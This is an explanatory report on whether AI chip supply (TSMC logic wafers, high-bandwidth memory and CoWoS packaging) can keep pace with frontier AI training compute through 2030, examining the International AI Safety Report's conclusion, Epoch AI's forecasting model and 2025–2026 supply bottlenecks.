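# Will AI chip production keep pace with demand for frontier AI training compute?

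## What did the International AI Safety Report conclude about chip supply, and on what grounds?

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is roughly a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have been increasing training compute about fourfold a year. Nearly all of this training runs on chips that only a few companies can make, so those companies' output partly determines how long the growth can last.

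An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, also counts chips from AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts measure their total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their combined operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100, which first shipped in late 2022, performs about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

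Making an AI chip takes three inputs:

- a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, which a fabrication plant (a "fab") makes on a disc called a wafer;
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data;
- advanced packaging, the step that joins die and memory into one working unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, calls its version CoWoS.

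The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.35x a year since 2010, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That is too slow to explain fourfold growth by itself. Most of the rest came from developers buying more chips, so the growth also depended on chip production.

### A verdict in one paragraph

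The International AI Safety Report concludes, in a single paragraph of Section 1.3.3, that limits on chip production are real but "unlikely" to stop the largest training runs from growing at the existing pace before 2030, provided that funding continues. It acknowledges that a fab takes three to five years to build and that shortages sometimes delay important components, but gives two reasons for its conclusion. First, a single AI company can own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time, so the biggest developers can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. Second, on existing production trends, a developer should be able to train a model with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, whereas the 4x-a-year trend would require only 10,000 times.

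The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 100,000 figure, because the point about shares adds little support. A company that goes from 10% of the world's chips to 40% gains one year of fourfold growth, and it can't repeat that increase.

The same experts also warn, in the key points that open Section 1.3, that today's pace is more likely to become infeasible after the 2020s. They list chip production among the reasons, along with data, financial capital and local energy supply.

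The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published eight months earlier in May 2024, was more pessimistic. It gave the same estimate of three to five years to build a fab and described many parts of the supply chain as hard to scale, including lithography, packaging and specialised chemicals. It concluded that AI chip supply chains "may not be able to adapt to demand", which might slow frontier companies' plans.

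Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* in August 2024. The January 2025 paragraph cites only this study for both of its findings, the 10% to 40% and the 100,000 against 10,000. Two members of the writing group, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, worked at Epoch AI. Relying on one careful study is acceptable, but it means the 96 experts' conclusion about chip supply is about as reliable as one model.

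### How the model works

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030: electric power, chip production, training data, and the delays that accumulate when many chips train one model.

The chip estimate starts from forecasts that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and assumes that the number of AI dies then grows by 30% to 100% a year. That range is based largely on suppliers' figures. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI lowered to about 35% in volume after allowing for price rises. Epoch AI lowered AMD's forecast from 70% to 60% in the same way. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently been growing by 30% to 100%, and because packaging and HBM were then the bottlenecks, the study assumes that they determine how fast chip production grows.

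The study also checks whether there is enough silicon. It estimates production of leading-edge wafers, which are used for the most advanced chips, at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing 5% to 20% a year. That gives a total of 10 million to 37 million wafers by 2030, with about 20% going to AI chips. Each wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so the AI share is enough for 56 million to 207 million dies of H100 size. This limit had little effect in the simulation. Two million H100s would have used only about 5% of TSMC's yearly capacity on the relevant process.

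The study also assumes that each year's new chips are 44% faster than the previous year's, which compounds to a ninefold gain over six years, and that chips accumulate from year to year. Together, these assumptions turn roughly a hundred million dies into several hundred million H100-equivalents.

To estimate how much of that stock one developer could use to train one model, Epoch AI looked at who owned the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. It found 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in total, of which Google, the largest holder, had 400,000 to 1.4 million. This is the basis for giving a single developer 10% to 40% of the stock. About 80% of the developer's chips would be free for training, while the rest did inference, which means running finished models for users. An appendix combines the two shares and gives the largest training run 26% of the world's stock, with a range of 16% to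 40%. The run would last two to nine months, closer to nine if progress in hardware and software stalls and closer to two if it speeds up.

Each input is a range, which the modellers say they chose using the evidence they could find and their own guesses and intuitions. They turned each range into a probability distribution and correlated some of the distributions. One correlation looks odd because it pairs longer training runs with faster growth in chip output, while the stated reason for it, that developers who are short of chips will train for longer, implies the opposite. Reversing this correlation would narrow the final range somewhat.

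The table shows the results, and its top row shows what the existing trend would require. The low and high cases are the bounds of an 80% confidence interval.

| Case for 2030 | H100-equivalents in one run | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to stay on trend | about 20 million | 2e29 | 10,000x |
| Low | 20 million | 1e29 | 5,000x |
| Median | 100 million | 9e29 | 45,000x |
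| High | 400 million | 5e30 | 250,000x |
| Upper bound: all TSMC capacity at 5 nanometres and below makes AI chips | not given | 1e30 to 2e31 | 50,000x to 1,000,000x |

The median case's 100 million chips are those used for a single training run, after the total stock has been divided up. If they are 26% of that stock, the world would have nearly 400 million H100-equivalents by then, about 25 times the 15 million it had in January 2026. The upper bound is a hypothetical case that assumes packaging and memory don't limit production and all of TSMC's advanced wafers go to AI chips from 2024 on, leaving none for other customers such as Apple.

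The top row can be reproduced from 20 million H100s, each with a rated 8-bit speed of 2e15 FLOP/s. Chips in a large cluster never reach their rated speed, so this calculation assumes 40% utilisation, which gives 1.6e22 FLOP/s for the whole cluster. A 150-day run, about 1.3e7 seconds, therefore uses about 2e29 FLOP, or 10,000 times GPT-4's 2e25. The low case has the same number of chips but half the compute, because the run lasts only about ten weeks.

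Epoch AI did a similar calculation and estimated that, if one developer can obtain at most a fifth of the world's supply, an on-trend training run would require about 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The developer's own hardware would cost about $200 billion for a three-month run, or about $100 billion for a six-month run. The study left largely open whether anyone would pay that much, which is why the 2025 conclusion is conditional on investment.

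### How much room the numbers leave

The 100,000x figure in the *International AI Safety Report* does not match the median, which is 45,000x. The most likely explanation is that someone rounded to the nearest power of ten. These estimates usually appear on logarithmic charts, where the difference is easy to miss. In the text, however, it raises the margin over the trend from 4.5 times to ten times. At fourfold growth a year, a margin of 4.5 times covers about 13 months of growth, and a margin of ten times covers about 20.

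At the bottom of the range, 1e29 FLOP, chips would support only half of what the trend requires, so the 80% interval includes futures in which chip supply breaks the trend before 2030. "Unlikely" is a fair description of that outcome. Comparing only 100,000 with 10,000 would leave a reader more confident than the model warrants.

It is also puzzling that chip supply could keep up with training runs for six years while growing more slowly. If the number of dies grows 1.3x to 2x a year and each die improves by 44% a year, new computing power grows roughly 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports growth within that range, at 2.5x a year since 2024. The compute used in training runs was growing 4x a year.

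Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while because frontier runs initially used a small share of the world's AI chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, about 1% or less of the world's stock at the start of that year. Raising that share to 26% would increase training compute at least 25-fold with no additional chips. Longer runs also help, as does the move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of the same hardware. None of these gains can continue for long. Once one run uses a quarter of the world's AI chips for half a year, training compute can't grow much faster than the chip supply, which gives good reason to take the warning about the years after 2030 seriously.

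The estimate depends most on the assumed growth rate of chip output. Six years of growth at 30% a year multiplies annual output by about 5, while six years at 100% multiplies it by 64. That thirteenfold difference alone would account for most of the gap between 20 million and 400 million H100-equivalents. Varying either the developer's share or the length of the training run across its range changes the estimate by about a factor of four. Wafer supply barely affects it as long as packaging and memory remain the tighter limits, as they were in 2024.

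The 80% share for training is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI reasons that developers should split their compute about equally between training models and running them. Suppose the two are equal in 2029, and training then grows fourfold. In 2030 there are four units of training for every unit spent running the previous year's models, so training takes 80% of the total. But this calculation assumes the fourfold growth whose feasibility is in question. If growth slowed, training's share would drop towards half, and the largest feasible run would shrink with it. The *International AI Safety Report* itself cites an estimate that running models accounted for 60% of the carbon emissions from Google's machine-learning infrastructure in 2022, which leaves 40% for training. Emissions are an imperfect proxy for chips, and the estimate covers only one company in one year, but it is hard to reconcile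 with 80%. Halving the training share would cut the median to about 4.5e29 FLOP, which is still a little over twice the trend.

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. A single data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would permit runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, and a network of sites across the United States 2e28 to 2e30, so the lower ends of both ranges fall well short of the trend. Its headline result for all four constraints together was 2e29, exactly on trend. But Epoch AI also thought the power supply would be easier to expand than chip production. The energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking, and Epoch AI judged that suppliers could add 100 gigawatts given three to five years' notice. New fabs need huge sums and highly specialised workers, and AI chips were already taking most of the advanced packaging capacity. If power companies add enough supply, chips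 will be the next constraint.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 repeated the chip paragraph almost word for word in a technical supplement, and still relied on the August 2024 study. It added that nobody knows whether investment will continue at such levels, and that this is a major reason why AI's capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. The chip paragraph kept the figure of 10,000 times GPT-4, although the report updated its numbers elsewhere. Training compute for the largest models was now growing about 5x a year, enough for a further 3,000-fold increase by 2030. The biggest runs had by then probably passed 1e26 FLOP, so the new trend leads to at least 3e29 FLOP, or 15,000 times GPT-4. That reduces the margin below the median estimate from a factor of 4.5 to at most 3.

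## Which step in making AI chips limits output?

The step that limits AI chip output has changed about once a year. Packaging was the main limit until early 2025, and memory was the main limit in the second half of that year. In 2026 the most advanced logic wafers also ran short, while packaging and memory stayed tight. Epoch AI's 2024 model assumed that packaging and memory would limit output and treated wafers as plentiful, so it barely allowed for the wafer shortage.

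### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia's best-selling AI chip at the end of 2025 was the B300. For a B300 that shipped on 31 December, TSMC was making the logic dies in early September, about 16 weeks earlier, and finished the wafer in late October. Testing a wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Nvidia also had to buy 288 gigabytes of HBM for each chip (an H100 needs 80) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, the three main suppliers. In early November, about eight weeks before shipment, the dies and memory entered TSMC's CoWoS line, which mounts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them. Final assembly and testing fill the remaining weeks. Epoch AI estimated these intervals from industry sources, and they vary from chip to chip.

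Each chip design needs a set amount of each input, so the scarcest one determines output:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip) and (packages the CoWoS lines can start)

Doubling the supply of logic dies doesn't increase AI chip output if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the limiting input. Output is also proportional to packaging yield, whichever input is limiting, because a failed package ruins the dies and memory already attached to it.

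### Why makers can't expand quickly

A logic or memory fab needs a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, before any machine can go in. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that a lack of cleanroom space was limiting both TSMC and the memory makers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the company's first-quarter 2026 call that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to the news site t.media.

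The cleanroom then needs machines, and the scarcest are the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In July, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottleneck because TSMC plans with its suppliers well in advance (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst on the same call noted that ASML had just announced an expansion, but for 2028. By October the finance chief was describing equipment supply as tight, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), although TSMC kept its spending plan. Packaging equipment has lead times of only seven to nine months, so packaging lines can grow faster than fabs.

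Chipmakers also deliberately limit expansion, because a fab costs billions of dollars and loses money if demand falls. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. In July Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. It still raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

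### Packaging and memory in 2025

Nobody publishes how much of each input goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI inferred the amounts from chip sales. It estimated how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon had sold each quarter, mostly from company revenue. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had built but not yet sold, and shifted the component use for each chip back to the weeks when production needed the components. It then used die sizes, yields and memory capacities to calculate how many components the chips required. For example, a million H100s require about 37,000 logic wafers, at 28 good dies per wafer and an assumed packaging yield of 97%.

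The last step was to divide by total supply. Epoch AI estimated logic supply by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then adjusting for TSMC's roughly 90% share of the market. It took HBM supply from the memory makers' figures and CoWoS capacity from trade reports, because TSMC doesn't disclose that capacity. Since most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly drawn values.

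The four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, meaning those made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI's fuller dataset, which dates logic use from the finished wafer, gives slightly lower shares:

| Input | Four companies' share, 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Four companies' spending, 2025 |
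|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% | $31.5 billion |

CoWoS exists largely to make AI chips, so AI companies would use most of it even in a glut, and a high share doesn't prove a shortage. The quarterly figures are better evidence. The four companies used 98% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025, then 83% to 86% for the rest of the year as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The 97% figure is uncertain because it depends on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigned to that quarter. But SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which also suggests that HBM was scarce.

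AI companies used 10% of advanced logic production, so they could grow for years by outbidding phone and PC makers for wafers. They already used 97% of HBM, so they could get much more only if memory makers produced more.

### The N3 shortage of 2026

Logic had much less room than the 10% figure suggests. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described the capacity of N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes, as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest. They estimated that AI would use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and projected 86% for 2027.

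These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's, which cover 2025 and count all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. That year, Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium2 and most of Google's TPUs still used 5-nanometre-class processes, and Apple alone probably bought more N3 wafers than all four AI companies together. Nearly all the AI chip companies then moved to N3 at the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and much of AMD's MI400 all use it, as do the processors and networking chips in Nvidia's new server racks. Chiam and colleagues count those supporting chips as AI demand, while Epoch AI counts only the AI chips themselves.

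The change is also large in absolute terms. Epoch AI's 10% comes to roughly 350,000 to 380,000 wafers in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, which must come from the roughly 40% of N3 output that AI doesn't use. Total N3 output must therefore exceed a million wafers, with AI using more than 600,000. AI would use far more N3 wafers in 2026 than advanced wafers of all kinds in 2025. Nvidia's older Blackwell chips, including the B300, need 5-nanometre-class wafers as well.

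SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts and its 2027 figure is a projection, but TSMC has since described the same shortage. In July an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number, but called the gap "very big". TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. For N3 it has made an exception, and according to 张 it now plans four more fabs:

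- Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027
- a further Tainan fab, in the first half of 2028
- Japan, in 2028

Until the first of these opens, extra N3 wafers have to come from existing plants. TSMC is pushing more wafers through its lines and converting 5-nanometre equipment to N3. Conversion adds less to AI chip supply than to N3 supply, because it leaves fewer 5-nanometre-class wafers for Blackwell chips, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

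If AI does take 86% of N3 in 2027, little of this logic capacity will be left to take from other customers, as happened with HBM in 2025. More supply would then depend on new N3 fabs and on N2, the next family, at 2 nanometres. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, but phone makers are moving to N2 as well.

### How fast packaging has grown

Chiam and colleagues called CoWoS "tight but easing" in March, partly because TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make. Four months later, Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He was answering a question about a rival's packaging, so he had a reason to sound relaxed about losing some of the business. But it would be odd for him to invent a shortage that holds back TSMC's own customers, and his statement is more recent. Demand for packaging probably grew faster than SemiAnalysis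 expected.

Even so, capacity has grown very quickly. Epoch AI took the table's figures up to 2025 and the lower figure for 2026 from trade publications. The other figures come from trade reports that TSMC has not confirmed.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000, or 130,000 in a higher report |
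| 2027 | 200,000 (reported plan) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (reported plan) |

Packaging grows 2.1x a year if it rises from about 14,500 wafers a month to 130,000 over the three years to 2026, or 1.9x a year if the 2026 figure is 100,000. In its 2024 model, Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow between 1.3x and 2x a year, so packaging has so far matched or slightly beaten the fastest case. The reported plans imply that growth will slow to about 1.4x a year from 2026 to 2028, near the bottom of that range.

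TSMC's own statements are more reliable but less specific. The company is building 13 fabs in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging but hasn't said how many are for packaging. It has allotted 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or $6 billion to $13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. According to t.media, Wei said in early 2026 that demand for CoWoS was growing about 80% a year. If demand kept growing at that rate for two years while capacity grew 1.4x a year, demand would rise 3.2-fold and supply would only double.

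Counting wafers also overstates growth in the number of chips, because packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes 5-reticle packages and is developing 9-reticle and 14-reticle versions. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits 16 of the 5-reticle packages, 9 of the 9-reticle packages or 5 of the 14-reticle packages. But larger packages hold more logic and memory, so computing power per wafer falls much less than the number of chips per wafer, if it falls at all.

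### Memory and the forecast to 2030

HBM is the most expensive input and the hardest to produce more of. It made up 60% of the four companies' component spending in 2025. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Manufacturers make it from the same kind of wafer as ordinary DRAM, but it needs about three times as much wafer area per bit. Part of each die is taken up by the vertical connections that link a stack, and one faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026, and to rise again with the next generation.

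Each new generation of AI chip also carries more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and SemiAnalysis expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. Memory makers now have less reason to favour HBM, because the shortage has raised ordinary DRAM prices so far that profit margins on it are close to or above those on contracted HBM. AI companies will probably have to pay more to get memory makers to switch additional wafers to HBM.

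SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It blamed the growing difficulty of advanced processes and the time it takes to build fabs. Some accounts of its earnings call say it has sold more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028, while others say it has sold everything through 2029. The lower figure counts signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years. The higher one, that DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out", also counts orders that customers are still negotiating (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). SK Hynix plans to keep its uncontracted capacity flexible (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*).

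SK Hynix has an obvious interest in predicting a shortage. Its operating margin was 80% that quarter, and its shares were down by about half from their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. It also said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, but buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. Its planned spending is stronger evidence. It plans to invest at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and considerably more in 2027. Customers have also paid deposits to back their contracts.

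But the company is hedging by building the shells of new fabs early, while opening their cleanrooms in stages and installing equipment only as demand appears, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. This limits its losses if AI spending falls, but supply will trail demand if spending holds up, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. A shortage through 2028 looks well supported. The forecast for 2029 and 2030 depends mostly on whether AI companies keep spending, which is also the condition attached to the International AI Safety Report's conclusion.

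Chip designers can get slightly more chips from the same amount of memory by putting fewer layers in each stack. Some of SK Hynix's customers are moving from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight. SK Hynix says denser dies in the next generation will make up much of the lost capacity per stack.

### Other suppliers

Packaging is the step with the most alternatives to TSMC. Intel's method, EMIB, joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer, and Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees for TPUs and Trainium. Specialist packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor can do CoWoS-type work, and Nvidia has used Amkor for some H200s. In July, Wei welcomed competition from Intel because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. That is a good reason to expect these alternatives to grow, but they are limited because the dies would still mostly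 come from TSMC.

Replacing TSMC's wafers is much harder. Samsung has won work on two Tesla chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. Intel has US government backing. Wei thinks a customer needs about five years to design for a new manufacturer's process, test it and reach volume production. TSMC benefits if customers believe this, but a customer that began in 2026 would need to move considerably faster to affect training runs before 2030. TSMC is also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, and insists on operating any shared fab itself.

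Weak phone sales could bring the quickest relief by freeing N3 wafers for AI chips. Sales may weaken because more expensive memory is raising phone prices. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5% of smartphones' N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 100,000 more Rubin chips, and moving 25% about 700,000. There was little sign of this shift by October. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, though some of that came from newer N2 chips.

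Falling phone and PC sales would also free up memory. If shipments of these devices fell 25%, the DRAM freed would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. SemiAnalysis thought a fall of 10% to 15% was more likely and believed the memory makers had already planned for it.

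## Is supply growing fast enough for frontier training?

Supply is growing fast enough so far, even though it is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, while the largest training runs have grown 4x to 5x a year. Frontier developers cover the difference by using a growing share of the world's chips. At current rates, they can keep doing so until sometime between late 2027 and 2030.

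Market demand for AI chips, meaning what all buyers together would purchase at current prices, clearly exceeds supply. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and TSMC and the memory makers can't fill their orders.

Frontier demand is the number of chips the largest training runs need to stay on trend. These runs may have enough chips even during a market shortage, because most AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing which adverts and videos people see, and a frontier developer can outbid the companies buying chips for that work. Training falls behind its trend only when the largest run needs more chips than one developer can get.

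### How fast chip sales have grown

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI chip supply had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it estimated that supply had grown roughly 6x in 2023 and about 2.5x a year since 2024, the latter a doubling every nine months.

Nearly all of the apparent slowdown between the January and October trends comes from the October trend starting later. In the January data, quarterly sales jump from about 90,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later, as the H100 replaced Nvidia's older A100. Only the January trend includes that roughly sixfold jump, and one year at 6x followed by two years at 2.5x averages 3.3x a year. Coverage may explain a little more of the difference, since Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. Those companies supplied about a quarter of the total in the first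 quarter of that year. Epoch AI did see signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived.

Both trends describe new capacity. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted the January trend to quarterly sales, although Epoch AI presented it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like installed capacity. Installed capacity tripled in 2025, while new capacity grew 2.7x. By the end of that year, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's January count was 15 million, probably because it stopped at the third quarter. Chips take a quarter or two to install, so only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at that point.

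If new capacity grows another 2.5x in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million. If new capacity keeps growing at that rate, the total will pass 400 million in early 2029. The 2024 model's median case implies roughly that total for 2030. Growth could well be slower. If packaging capacity grows 1.4x a year, as TSMC's reported plans imply, and chips improve by 44% a year, as the 2024 model assumed, new capacity will only double each year. Even then, the total would pass 400 million before the end of 2029.

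Nvidia's newest sales figures show little sign of a slowdown. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in its first $20 billion. Epoch AI's October trend includes no Rubin sales, because Nvidia had recognised none by July.

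Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, 12% more than the $115.8 billion it just reported. But that quarter has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. Weekly revenue would therefore rise only about 4%. For its 2028 fiscal year, which covers most of 2027, Nvidia now expects revenue to grow about 75% (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026)). Chips give about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so that growth would mean about 2.3 times as much computing power as the year before. The increase will be smaller if Nvidia raises prices, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing for that year.

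Google's chip supply is growing faster, from a smaller base. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Shipments rose about 65% in one quarter, and their total computing power doubled. Those TPUs had more than twice the computing power of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data for the first quarter of 2024. Broadcom's chief executive thinks the company's AI business may double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

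### How long developers can keep taking a larger share

Training compute for notable models has grown 4.1x a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (range 4x to 6x). If the largest run's compute grows 4x a year and supply grows 2.5x, the run's share of supply grows 1.6x a year (4 ÷ 2.5).

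How long this can continue depends on a frontier run's starting share of installed capacity and the highest share it could reach. A frontier run used about 2.5% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast that Google DeepMind commissioned. In the 2024 model, the largest run could use up to about 26%. The share could therefore grow roughly tenfold, which would take log(10) ÷ log(g) years, where g is the factor by which the share grows each year.

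| Growth in training compute | Growth in supply | Yearly rise in share | Years a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 2.0x | 3.3 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.6x | 4.9 |
| 4x | 3x | 1.3x | 8.0 |
| 5x | 2x | 2.5x | 2.5 |
| 5x | 2.5x | 2.0x | 3.3 |
| 5x | 3x | 1.7x | 4.5 |

If chip supply grows 2.5x a year from September 2025, when Epoch AI published the 2.5% estimate, it would support fourfold annual growth in training compute until mid-2030, but fivefold growth only until about the start of 2029.

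A 26% share for one run looks high compared with what developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of their use at the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, the number running at that time if installation takes one quarter.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
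| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together used about 38% of running chips, or about half if chips take two quarters to install. The International AI Safety Report's range of 10% to 40% for a single company refers to ownership, which can be a misleading guide to how much compute a company uses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind probably used less than half of that, while OpenAI rents nearly all the compute it uses.

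OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed its power capacity, and a separate estimate from its cloud spending gives almost the same result. Anthropic's figure is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even if it had put all of its research compute into one run, that run would have used only 5% to 7% of the world's running chips. If a developer obtained 20% of the world's compute and put half of it into one run, the run would use 10% of the total, four times a frontier run's share in 2025. With supply growing 2.5x a year, runs would reach that share around August 2028 if training compute grows 4x a year, or in autumn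 2027 if it grows 5x. Unless one company comes to dominate the industry, 10% is a more realistic ceiling than 26%.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the world total triples, they will double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

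More recent spending figures fit this pattern. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It has rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI built to train its own models.

### Have training runs reached 100 times GPT-4?

The International AI Safety Report also forecast that by the end of 2026 the largest runs would use about 2e27 FLOP, or 100 times GPT-4's compute. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5e26 FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so one more year of fourfold growth would have met the forecast in mid-2026.

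Public information doesn't show whether any developer has done so. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, and OpenAI is the only one of the five big developers that has disclosed how its total capacity has changed.

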